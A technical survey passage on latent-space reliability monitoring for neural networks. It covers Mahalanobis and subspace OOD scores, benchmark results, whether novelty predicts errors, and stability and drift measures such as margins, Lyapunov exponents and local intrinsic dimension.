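Suppose a latent vector has d coordinates that vary independently with standard deviation 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is a sum of d random terms, with mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). The ratio of standard deviation to mean is therefore √(2/d), which is 100% in two dimensions but 4.5% in a thousand, where the nearest training vector is hardly nearer than the farthest.

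Squared Mahalanobis distance sums over every coordinate, so novelty in only a few is hard to notice. In 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance of familiar inputs from their mean averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. If an unfamiliar input lies three standard deviations off in ten of the coordinates, that adds 10 × 3² = 90, or two standard deviations of the score. When the score uses only those ten coordinates, familiar inputs average 10 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the same 90 is twenty standard deviations, but a score that uses ten other coordinates would miss the difference.

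Subspace methods therefore measure distance only in selected directions, or treat groups of directions separately. An obvious choice is the leading principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the training vectors vary most. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, show that these can be the wrong ones. They rewrite the squared Mahalanobis distance as

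y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_N²/λ_N,

where yᵢ is the vector's offset from the mean along the i-th component and λᵢ is the variance of the training vectors along it. Dividing by a small λᵢ magnifies small departures in directions where the training data hardly vary.

In one CIFAR-10 classifier, the first nine of 512 components held about 70% of the variance. A simple classifier using only those nine reached 94.1% accuracy, as good as with all 512, while one using the other 503 reached only 20.5%. But the other 503 were more useful for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.881 with the first nine components, 0.941 with the rest and 0.939 with all of them. Replacing the class means with a single overall mean also gave 0.939. The score's success on house numbers therefore came mostly from information that the classifier hardly used, which helps explain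 how the score could work even though its bell curves fit badly.

The relative Mahalanobis distance, from *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), targets unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training classes, where the ordinary distance often fails. It subtracts a background distance:

R(x) = min over c of [M_c(x) − M₀(x)].

M_c is the squared distance to the mean of class c, as before, and M₀ is the squared distance to the mean of all training vectors, using their overall covariance. Where the classes don't differ, the two distances contain the same terms, which cancel. If the classes in the 1,000-dimensional example differ in only ten coordinates, the random variation in the other 990 disappears, but so does any novelty there, which Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment suggests can be useful. The relative distance is one version of the density ratio that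 Le Lan and Dinh suggest, with the whole training set as the background. In Müller and Hein's tests, it had an average false acceptance rate of 41.8%, barely better than the ordinary distance, and 38.9% after normalisation, which was worse than Mahalanobis++.

Shin and Kim select different directions for each class. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each latent vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. For each class, they take the 16 directions most active in its training images and compute a Mahalanobis distance along these directions, using the class's own covariance. This covariance is only a 16 by 16 matrix, so 300 images per class are enough to estimate it. They then put the distance and an existing novelty score on the same scale, and add half the distance to the score.

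The addition, called PLUS, raised the AUROC on unfamiliar images similar to the training classes for all 18 scores tested, on all seven networks. Random 16-dimensional subspaces gave no such gain over Mahalanobis++. Principal components computed separately for each class did slightly better than the autoencoder's directions on two of the three main networks and worse on the third, so the autoencoder is not essential. For 1,000 classes, PLUS needs 32 to 126 MB of storage and takes at most 0.2% as long as a typical pass through the network.

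The directions can also come from the network's weights. A 2026 thesis at the University of Bologna builds reliability indicators from projections of latent vectors onto a layer's weight directions. For example, a weight matrix that triples the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.1 shrinks the vector (0, 5) to (0, 0.5). Finding these directions requires no training data, but deciding which projections are unusual requires comparing them with projections from familiar inputs.

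### Which layer to measure

The best layer depends on the images. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) combined Mahalanobis scores from four depths of a network, with weights chosen using one set of unfamiliar images at a time. The weights were highest for early layers on some tissue images, middle layers on some endoscopic video and late layers on ImageNet. A combination tuned with examples of unfamiliar images reached an average AUROC of 0.984 on medical images but 0.544 on ImageNet.

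Their own method, PRISM, avoids this tuning. It normalises the vectors from several layers, joins them into one long vector and keeps the first 512 principal components. The score multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those components by the residual energy, which is the squared length of the part outside them. If the chosen subspace were the horizontal axis and a vector differed from the mean by (3, 4), the residual energy would be 4² = 16. Including the residual energy lets the score account for the low-variance directions that dimension reduction discards.

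On ImageNet, PRISM's AUROC was 0.900, practically the same as the 0.899 of Mahalanobis++ at the last layer. On endoscopic video it reached 0.926, against 0.717 for Mahalanobis++ and 0.400 for softmax confidence, which was worse than guessing. Varying the number of components from 128 to 768 changed the overall average by less than 0.005. The kind of distance mattered more, since the residual alone gave 0.957 on medical images, better than the full score's 0.949, but only 0.764 on ImageNet. PRISM added less than 1% to the running time in batches of at least 16 images.

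### Results for close and distant images

OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, separates unfamiliar images that resemble the training classes from more distant ones. Shin and Kim's results from November 2026 cover three ImageNet classifiers: the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The table gives the AUROC on close images, then on distant ones. GEN is a refined confidence score that uses only the network's output.

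| Score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.735 / 0.860 | 0.760 / 0.852 | 0.768 / 0.863 |
| GEN | 0.763 / 0.914 | 0.769 / 0.898 | 0.790 / 0.910 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.739 / 0.907 | 0.686 / 0.903 | 0.714 / 0.892 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.790 / 0.927 | 0.554 / 0.741 | 0.752 / 0.915 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.800 / 0.926 | 0.767 / 0.862 | 0.782 / 0.923 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.799 / 0.933 | 0.747 / 0.951 | 0.789 / 0.937 |
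| Relative, normalised | 0.801 / 0.926 | 0.758 / 0.852 | 0.797 / 0.924 |
| Mahalanobis++ with PLUS | 0.811 / 0.923 | 0.782 / 0.955 | 0.809 / 0.930 |

On distant images, Mahalanobis++ clearly beats both output scores. On close images, it beats GEN only on ViT-B/16, and on ResNet-50 it does worse than even plain softmax confidence. Even on ViT-B/16, it falsely accepts 66% of close images, compared with 25% of distant ones. On ResNet-50 with normalisation, switching to the relative distance, which subtracts the background, raises the AUROC on close images by 0.011 but lowers it on distant ones by 0.099, as we would expect if the cancelled directions helped to identify distant images.

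Flaws in the test images can make a score look worse or better than it is. Some collections of "unfamiliar" images contain objects from the ImageNet classes, so a score that correctly accepts those images appears to fail. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 popular collections with smaller samples that other researchers had cleaned of such images. With the best score for each collection, the classifier EVA02-L had an average false acceptance rate of 22.6% on the full collections and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. Unfamiliar images also usually come from a different source than the familiar ones, so a score may look good because it detects the difference in source rather than the new kind of object.

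Rozumnyi and colleagues removed that second clue by looking for unfamiliar images inside ImageNet's validation set. They found 655 whose objects belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet. They tried 21 scores on eight classifiers, and the lowest false acceptance rate was 64.4%. Scores from the Mahalanobis family were the best on six of the eight. On EVA02-L, Mahalanobis++ accepted 65.0% of these images, compared with 16.9% on NINCO, an earlier collection that its makers had checked for ImageNet objects. Sampling error with 655 images is at most about four percentage points, far too small to explain the gap.

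A latent space can still contain the information needed to reject most of these images. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested SigLIP2-g, a network that maps images and text into the same space, by comparing each image with the names of the ImageNet classes. The best score based on those names alone accepted 71.8% of the unfamiliar images. Adding names of similar-looking objects suggested by a language model lowered the rate to 51.3%, and adding the correct names of the unfamiliar objects lowered it to 6.0%. The correct names wouldn't be available in practice, but the result shows that an image close to the familiar classes can be even closer to the correct name.

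## Does far from the training data mean wrong?

A latent vector far from the training data often accompanies a wrong answer, but either can occur without the other. Most of the AUROCs in the previous section measure how well a score detects images from a new source. But someone relying on the network needs to know whether its answer is wrong, and a vehicle designer also needs to know whether a wrong answer would do harm.

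### Novelty, error and consequence

Novelty, error and consequence can each occur without the other two. Novelty describes the input, error describes the output, and consequence describes what the whole system does next. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10's test images, and a classifier still labelled 80.4% of them correctly, compared with 93.7% of the originals. Most of the brightened images were new but didn't cause an error. The same classifier mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images. Those images can't have been new, and nothing depended on the answers. A bad consequence can also follow a correct output on a familiar input, for example if a car's network correctly predicts that the vehicle ahead will stop but the planner brakes too late.

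These differences limit even a perfect novelty detector. Suppose we mix the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with 10,000 pictures of objects from other classes. The classifier gets about 630 of the test images wrong. It also gets all of the other pictures wrong, because none of its labels fits them. A perfect novelty detector rejects the 10,000 new pictures but accepts all the test images, so it misses 630 errors, about 6% of all errors. If we use the brightened images instead, the classifier makes 1,960 errors on them. The detector then misses 630 of 2,590 errors, or 24%, and also rejects 8,040 correct answers. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector on 18 combinations of network and new classes, and in most of them it missed more than 7% of the errors. It did worse on blurred, brightened or pixelated images and on adversarial examples.

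Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, separate error from consequence in a simulated car that predicts how other vehicles will move. When the car wrongly predicts that parked cars will turn, its driving doesn't suffer. When it wrongly predicts that a stopped truck will move off, it changes lane and collides. To tell such cases apart, they look back at each decision and use the planner's own preferences to give every possible manoeuvre a probability, given what the other drivers really did. The regret of a decision is

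max over a of P(a | what the others did) − P(chosen manoeuvre | what the others did).

The collision has a regret of 0.56, compared with 0.34 for a sharp swerve around traffic at an intersection. Nakamura and colleagues took 96 simulated scenes and picked the 20 with the largest prediction errors and the 20 with the highest regret. The two selections overlapped by only 35%. In one of the high-error scenes, most of the error came from a faraway vehicle that the car kept predicting would change lanes.

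Retraining the predictor on 20 high-regret scenes reduced the collision cost in other high-regret scenes by 65%, compared with 33% for 20 random scenes, but the test covered only three scenes. A car can't use regret as a warning because calculating it requires knowing what the other drivers did next. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) has a similar limitation. Its method ignores changes that don't affect a robot's task because it relies on how well the robot performs in a new environment. But it needs a handful of trials there, so the robot may have to fail a few times before the method detects a problem.

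### What an oracle can and can't separate

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that scores from a classifier are unsuited even to detecting novelty. A distance score measures whether a latent vector is unusual, not whether the input came from another source. They tested this on four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, and divided the Mahalanobis score's errors into those caused by indistinguishable features and those caused by irrelevant ones.

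Li and colleagues estimated the first part by training an "oracle", a linear classifier, on latent vectors labelled as coming from familiar or unfamiliar images. They tested it on other vectors from the same two sources. A real monitor has less information than the oracle because it has no examples of the unfamiliar images. If the oracle can't separate the two groups, a score computed from the same vectors shouldn't be able to either. They therefore treat the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 as an error that no score based on these vectors can remove.

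For example, suppose that a fifth of the unfamiliar images have latent vectors distributed exactly like those of familiar images, and the rest are easy to recognise. The best possible score ranks the easy ones correctly every time and the others half the time, so its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The encoder causes the 0.1 shortfall, as in feature collapse.

Strictly, the bound comes from the best possible classifier, which a linear one may not match. If the familiar vectors fill a disc and the unfamiliar ones form a ring around it, no straight line separates the two groups, but distance from the centre separates them perfectly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle is a proxy. It seems reasonable, since it beat the best existing score on all twelve networks in a later test, but "irreducible" is too strong for the error it leaves.

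Irrelevant features cause errors when the two groups differ in only a few directions but the score also adds up variation in hundreds of others. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues computed principal components from the familiar and unfamiliar vectors together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the transformers it removed nearly all of the error that the oracle could avoid. If the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.75, the chosen components raised it to 0.86 and the oracle reached 0.90, then indistinguishable features would account for 0.10 of the 0.25 total error, irrelevant features for 0.11 and other causes for 0.04.

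A monitor can't make this choice in practice, because the right choice depends on which unfamiliar images will arrive. On the smaller transformer, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's classes, improved detection of those objects but made the score much worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to cancel irrelevant directions using only familiar images, helped the transformers little or not at all.

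A one-dimensional example from the same paper illustrates the trade-off. Familiar values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. An accurate model of the familiar data scores a value by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model whose mean is extremely far to the left fits the familiar data very badly, but it ranks larger values as more novel and so reaches 0.921. If the unfamiliar values were centred on −2 instead, the accurate model would still score 0.855, while the other would fall to 0.079. The accurate model is therefore the safer choice when we don't know where the unfamiliar values will lie, even though a different scoring rule would do better in each case.

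Indistinguishable features are easiest to see in a small network. Li and colleagues trained one to classify CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the latent vectors of dog images overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing.

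*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, includes a similar case. Most surgical images from a new source had latent vectors near those of one familiar instrument, the grasper. The classifier's average confidence in the label "grasper" was 94% on the new images and 79% on the familiar ones. Scores based on its output had an average AUROC of only 0.337.

However, some apparent failures come from errors in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found the same kind of gap between an oracle and ordinary scores on other benchmarks, but it also found that one benchmark counted a class from the training data as unfamiliar. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

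### Unfamiliar radar images that were easier to classify

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested whether novelty can serve as a proxy for accuracy. They trained 50 copies of a network, each from different random starting weights, to sort radar images into ten classes. The training images were simulations with heavy random noise, added because it helped the networks classify real radar images. For each test image, the researchers computed Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score from the 256-number latent vector. They flagged the image as novel if its score exceeded that of 99% of a reference set of noisy simulations. The table gives the range across four networks they selected to cover low to high accuracy.

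| Test images | Flagged as novel | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.3–1.6% | 93.7–96.1% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48.3–92.0% | 91.0–99.1% |
| Real, similar viewing angles | 15.8–32.1% | 69.0–87.2% |
| Real, steeper viewing angle | 81.6–95.6% | 26.3–80.7% |

The score flagged the clean simulations far more often than the real images from similar angles, yet the networks classified the clean simulations more accurately. Removing the noise made the images less like the training data but also easier to classify. The comparison somewhat favors the networks, because they had trained on noisy copies of 806 of the 1,345 clean images. Among the real images from the steeper angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate, though this set contained only 114 images.

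Rainey and colleagues also compared all 50 networks to see whether those with fewer flags on a set were more accurate on it. The correlation was statistically significant only for the real images from similar angles, where it was 0.36. On the other three sets it ranged from −0.13 to 0.26. They conclude that this kind of novelty detection is not a good proxy for whether a network can do its task.

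That conclusion holds for comparisons between sets of images, but their figures for individual images are more encouraging. On the real images from similar angles, all four networks were less accurate on flagged images than on the others, by 10 to 24 percentage points. The most accurate network got 77.8% of its flagged images right and 91.7% of the rest. Its flags covered 32% of the images but 56% of the errors. Still, a system that rejected every flagged image would have discarded about 336 correct answers to avoid 96 wrong ones.

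### Would a broader encoder help?

One reply to Li and colleagues is that an encoder trained on more varied data will preserve more of the differences between inputs. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) supports this with DINOv2, an encoder trained on a large collection of images without class labels. Novelty detection using its latent vectors outperformed earlier methods. Training the encoder further on ImageNet's classes made the results worse on three of four sets of unfamiliar images, as we would expect if learning to classify leads an encoder to discard differences that don't affect the class.

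Training an encoder on broader data reduces the problem without removing it. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, including the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images. Indistinguishable features still caused over 5 percentage points of its error on ImageNet-OOD. Irrelevant features also remained a problem, because recording more differences doesn't identify which ones will matter. Some gains from broader training may come from test objects appearing in the training data. Detection improved sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied the images in ImageNet-OOD.

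### Can a score aim at errors instead?

Another response is to design scores that predict errors and test them on errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, did this with 77 altered versions of ImageNet, including blurred photographs, drawings and naturally difficult images. All the objects belong to ImageNet's classes, so the classifier can be right about any of them. The table gives the average AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones.

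| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.456 | 0.802 | 0.786 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY | 0.854 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis score did worse than guessing, although on the same architecture it had detected distant unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.927. The test is hard for novelty scores because it computes a separate AUROC for each altered version. If every image in a set is equally blurred, detecting the blur doesn't help to pick out the wrong answers. Novelty scores would probably have done better on a mixture of clean and badly blurred images.

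Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, combines latent distance with softmax confidence, using a weight tuned on ordinary images. To compute the distance, it removes the first 512 principal components, which mostly separate the classes, and measures how far the rest of an image's representation lies from those of correctly classified training images with the predicted label. Confidence already contains most of the information in the usual distances. For example, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set improved the score by 5.6 percentage points when distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 when it was combined with confidence.

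The method matched or beat confidence in 379 of 385 tests across five networks, and it never trailed by more than 0.0002. Its average gain was also small, at most 0.009 on the networks in the table, though there was more to gain where confidence was weaker. It can't detect a confident error if the image looks like a typical member of the wrong class.

Latent distance helps more when some inputs belong to no known class. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accepted an answer only if it passed one threshold for novelty and another for confidence. When they mixed ImageNet's test images with unfamiliar images very different from them, adding the Mahalanobis score to confidence lowered the error rate among accepted answers from 9.8% to 7.7%, averaged over all levels of strictness. When the unfamiliar images were more similar to ImageNet's, the error rate fell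 only from 24.1% to 22.6%. These gains are optimistic because they chose the best pair of thresholds using the test images, so adding a score could never make the result worse.

### Does a monitor need to detect a new source?

One could also accept much of Li and colleagues' argument and reply that a monitor only needs to find unreliable answers. This works when the change to the input leaves the correct label the same. If a classifier recognises a cat in a brightened photograph, missing the change does no harm, and an alarm would discard a good answer. Li and colleagues themselves recommend deciding whether the goal is to detect such changes or to cope with them. In one of their tests, training a classifier to be uncertain about a set of outside images improved its detection of most kinds of new objects but lowered its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by over 10%.

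The reply doesn't work for objects outside the known classes. Every answer the three-class network gives for a dog is wrong, so failing to recognise the dog as new means missing an error. The oracle's limit then applies to detecting errors too, because familiar cats and unfamiliar dogs have nearly the same latent vectors but need opposite verdicts.

Training on examples of what the monitor should reject helps only if the examples are representative. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines, and a third class, "other", made up of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Supervised probes have the same problem. For example, the OpenVLA probe's results were much weaker under camera jitter.

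## How is stability measured, for one output and for a whole model?

A distance score misses inputs that lie among the training data but close to a decision boundary, like the point (−0.1, 0) in the two-class sketch. Finding them requires a measure of stability. For one output, such a measure estimates how far the latent vector could move before the answer changes, or how strongly the network magnifies small changes. Other measures summarise a whole model in one number, which may help an engineer choose between models but can't be used to distinguish a model's good outputs from its bad ones.

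### Margin and slope

Suppose a classifier scores its top class at least 2 points above every other class, and these gaps change by at most 4 per unit of latent distance. Closing a gap takes a move of at least 2/4 = 0.5, so no latent change smaller than 0.5 can alter the decision. In general, the answer can't change within a distance of

r = m / L,

where m is the smallest gap between the top score and another score, and L is the most that any such gap can change per unit of distance. The true distance to the nearest point where the answer changes is the margin, and r is a lower bound on it.

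The slopes come from the Jacobian, the matrix J of rates at which each class score changes with each latent coordinate. A small latent change dh alters the scores by about J dh, and the largest singular value of J is the largest factor by which J can stretch such a change. Since a gap is the difference of two scores, its slope is at most √2 times this singular value. A largest singular value of 2.83 would give the 4 in the example.

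The Jacobian describes the slope at only one point, but the bound needs a limit that holds throughout the surrounding region. If the gap is 2 and falls by only 0.1 per unit at the latent vector, dividing 2 by 0.1 gives a margin of 20, but the real margin may be 0.3 if the gap drops steeply a little further on. A limit that holds everywhere is called a Lipschitz constant. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, point out that most common layers have one, so a network built from them does too. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a limit that holds for the whole network, but it can be far too high. For ten layers that can each double a distance, the product is 1,024, which would guarantee the answer only within about 0.001.

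At the last layer before the class scores, no estimate is needed. Each score there is s_c = w_c · h + b_c, and the distance to the boundary between the top class a and another class b is exactly

(s_a − s_b) / ‖w_a − w_b‖.

The runner-up class doesn't always have the nearest boundary. If the runner-up has a gap of 2 and a denominator of 4, its boundary is at a distance of 0.5, but another class with a gap of 3 and a denominator of 10 has a boundary at 0.3. A monitor therefore has to check every class. With only two classes, the denominator is the same for all inputs, so the margin ranks inputs exactly as softmax confidence does and has no incremental value. Both measures can also be high for unsupported inputs, such as the point (−30, 0), which has a margin of 30.

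### Agreement under random changes

A simpler test adds small random changes and counts how often the answer stays the same. It works with any network, but random changes are an inefficient way to find a nearby boundary. Suppose a flat boundary lies 0.5 away in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. The noise moves the vector by about 0.25 × √1000 = 7.9, almost sixteen times the distance to the boundary. But the answer changes only when the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary exceeds 0.5, which happens 2.3% of the time. With ten noisy copies, the chance of seeing at least one changed answer is about 21%. This helps explain why random noise rarely changes an image's class when a much smaller deliberate change would.

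Agreement can also fail to predict errors. In the OpenVLA experiment, it did no better than guessing. *What Matters for Diffusion-Friendly Latent Manifold?* (2026) applies a related test to image decoders, measuring whether nearby latent vectors produce images that look alike. It does this to find latent spaces that suit image generators, not to detect bad outputs.

### Lyapunov exponents

In a chaotic system, a Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which small differences grow over time. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, treat the layers of a network as the time steps. For a network with ℓ hidden layers, they define the exponent at an input x as

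λ(x) = (1/ℓ) log Λ₁(x),

where Λ₁ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian from the input to the last hidden layer. A positive exponent means that some small change grows on its way through the network. If 16 layers together stretch a change fivefold, the exponent is ln 5 / 16, or about 0.10.

Storm and colleagues first trained small networks to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. High exponents formed a ridge along the circle, because the network has to be sensitive there. Two points on either side of the circle may be only 0.01 apart but need outputs of +1 and −1, so the network has to magnify the difference between them about 200-fold. Elsewhere, it doesn't need to magnify differences, because neighbouring points need the same output.

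They then computed the exponents for a classifier of handwritten digits with 16 hidden layers of 20 units each. Exponents were small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster and larger between clusters. The error rate on test images rose with the exponent, and so did the uncertainty of a group of ten networks trained from different starting weights. But softmax confidence also falls near a boundary, and they did not test whether the exponent provides any information beyond that confidence.

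In another test, Storm and colleagues altered an image of a 9 step by step towards a 4. The exponent rose as the image approached the boundary and fell again on the other side. A monitor that measures the exponent only for the final image could therefore miss such an attack.

The ridges were sharpest in deep, narrow networks and faded as the layers got wider. A very wide network can separate the classes by spreading its inputs over many dimensions, and the largest singular value then becomes nearly the same for every input. Most networks in use have far more than 20 units per layer, so the result for digits may not carry over to them.

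### Local intrinsic dimension

Latent vectors near a given point often vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. The number of these directions is the local intrinsic dimension. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows roughly as rᵈ, so the spacing of the neighbours gives an estimate of d. If Q_j is the distance to the j-th nearest of T neighbours, the usual estimate is

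m = [ (1/(T−1)) Σ log(Q_T / Q_j) ]⁻¹,

with the sum running from j = 1 to T − 1. For neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, as on a line, the estimate is 1.27. For distances 1, √2, √3 and 2, as on a plane, every logarithm is half as large and the estimate is 2.53. With more neighbours, the two estimates approach 1 and 2.

In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) applied this to the language model Llama 2's answers to four sets of questions. They used the latent vector of each answer's last token (a word or part of one) and that vector's 500 nearest neighbours. Correct answers tended to have a lower dimension. The researchers attribute this to false answers mixing the human text of the question with less natural text from the model.

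Without example answers in the prompt, the score's AUROC for correctness averaged 0.746 on the smaller of two Llama models and 0.764 on the larger. Semantic entropy, which samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.694 and 0.736. With five examples in the prompt, the score led by at most 0.01, and semantic entropy did better in one of the four comparisons. The neighbourhoods were also not very local, since 500 neighbours is a quarter of the 2,000 answers generated for each set of questions.

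Schulte and Rügamer show that such estimates don't track the true dimension. A layer with Lipschitz constant L maps everything within a distance r of a point to within Lr of that point's image. As the radius shrinks, the share of the data within it therefore can't fall faster after the layer than before it, so the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. Yet the usual estimates rise over the early layers of image classifiers, and Schulte and Rügamer found the same in three language models. The estimates are also much too low when the true dimension is high. This doesn't invalidate the AUROCs for Llama 2, but the score used there is better understood as a measure of how neighbours are spaced than as a count of directions.

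A low local dimension isn't always a good sign, either. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) compares the local dimension of a model's outputs with that of the real data to explain how generators come to copy training examples. In the extreme case, the dimension at a point is zero because the model can only reproduce the training example there. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) estimates the local dimension for each sample at each layer and uses it as a novelty score to find distorted inputs.

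### Local geometry in image generators

An image generator's decoder turns latent vectors into images, so its Jacobian describes how the image changes as the latent vector moves. Humayun, Amara and colleagues (2025), in *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?*, derive three quantities from this mapping:

- Local scaling is the sum of the logarithms of the Jacobian's non-zero singular values, and measures how much the decoder expands volume.
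- Local rank measures how many directions share in the stretching.
- Local complexity measures how abruptly the mapping itself changes nearby.

If the singular values are 4 and 0.5, the decoder doubles areas, so the scaling is ln 2, or 0.69. The rank is about 1.4 instead of 2, because one singular value is much larger than the other. Where the decoder expands volume, it spreads the same number of latent vectors over a larger set of images, so each image is less likely. Scaling therefore acts as a novelty score for the generator's own outputs, as long as the latent vectors are evenly spread and no two of them produce the same image.

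The relation between scaling and image quality is nonlinear. Humayun and colleagues sorted 50,000 images by the scaling of the decoder in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. For generated images, human preference as predicted by a model rose slightly with scaling and then dropped at the highest values, especially when the generator followed its prompt less strictly. The variety of the images also rose and then fell. Adding noise to an image raised the scaling, while blur and fog lowered it. When the researchers moved away from the latent vectors of a cat, a dog and a fox, the images broke down while the scaling fell, so an alarm triggered only by high scaling would miss these failures.

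In *Geometric Decoupling*, Liang, Chen and Lai (2026) used similar measures on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. They compared 500 images from ordinary prompts with 500 from prompts for odd objects, such as a melting chair. For picking out the odd ones, scaling had an AUROC of 0.199, complexity 0.427, and the ratio of complexity to a measure of fine detail 0.816. The paper counts scaling as a failure, but reversing its sign gives an AUROC of 0.801, nearly as good as the ratio's. To use scaling this way, one would have to know the sign in advance. The paper reports elsewhere that scaling surges for odd images, whereas an AUROC of 0.199 means that it was usually lower for them. The test also has the limitation that it measures whether a prompt was odd, and an odd prompt can still produce a good image.

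### Jumps from one moment to the next

A system that runs continuously produces a sequence of latent vectors h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. The simplest measure of drift is the size of each step,

Δ_t = ‖h_{t+1} − h_t‖.

Suppose a car's camera takes 20 frames a second, and three frames in a row have the latent vectors (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (−2, 0) in the two-class sketch. Each vector lies at the centre of a class, as far from the boundary as a typical training image, so neither its novelty score nor its margin would be unusual. But the sequence represents an obstacle that appeared and vanished within a tenth of a second. If the usual step between frames is 0.1, two steps of 4 indicate a fault in the camera or the encoder, or a scene that changed very fast.

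A large step can also be correct, for example when a pedestrian comes out from behind a van or the car enters a tunnel, so a rule that acts on drift has to allow for real changes in the scene. The choice of layer matters too, because in a network like openpilot's, the vector that includes a memory of earlier frames may smooth out a jump that is obvious in the vector for the current frame.

Measuring each step separately can miss slow drift. Forty steps of 0.1 in the same direction carry the vector from the centre of one class to the centre of the other, although no single step is unusual. If the steps alternate back and forth instead, the vector ends where it started. The path length is 4 in both cases, so a monitor must also measure the distance between the start and end points, which is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second.

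Liang and colleagues measured steps and path lengths in this way, but while gradually blending one sample of random noise into another instead of over time. Odd prompts produced paths through latent space that were 18% longer than those from ordinary prompts, though the ends of the paths were only about 4% further apart. The odd prompt had the larger maximum step in only 57% of the pairs, but the larger 90th-percentile step in 73%. If the same holds for sequences in time, a run of fairly large steps may be better evidence of trouble than one big jump.

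### Measures of a whole model

*Geometric Stability* introduces a statistic called Shesha, which measures how consistent a representation is across its coordinates. It splits the coordinates at random into two halves and uses each half to compute the cosine distance (which depends on the angle between two vectors) for every pair of inputs. It then calculates the rank correlation between the two lists of distances and averages the result over 30 random splits. A value of 1 means both halves order the pairs identically, and 0 means the two orderings are uncorrelated.

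The Shesha score depends on the coordinate axes. Suppose a network stores every feature twice, as (u, u). A random split of the coordinates often puts one copy in each half, so the halves tend to agree. Rotating each pair by 45 degrees turns it into (√2u, 0). This preserves all lengths and distances in the full space, but now only one half can contain the feature. In one demonstration, a rotation cut Shesha from 0.903 to nearly zero. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of the similarity between two representations, stayed at 1 because rotations don't affect it.

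Shesha can't by itself determine how often a network is wrong. If we rotate the last latent vector and rotate the final layer's weights to match, every output stays exactly the same, but Shesha may drop sharply.

The paper compares Shesha with CKA across 2,463 encoder configurations from seven domains, including images, language, proteins and recordings from neurons. Most of the configurations are altered versions of encoders, and the relation between the two measures depends on how the encoder was altered.

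| Configurations | Number | Correlation of Shesha with CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random projections, subsets of features, added noise | 1,278 | +0.75 |
| Unaltered encoders | 237 | +0.33 |
| Compressed to principal components | 948 | −0.47 |

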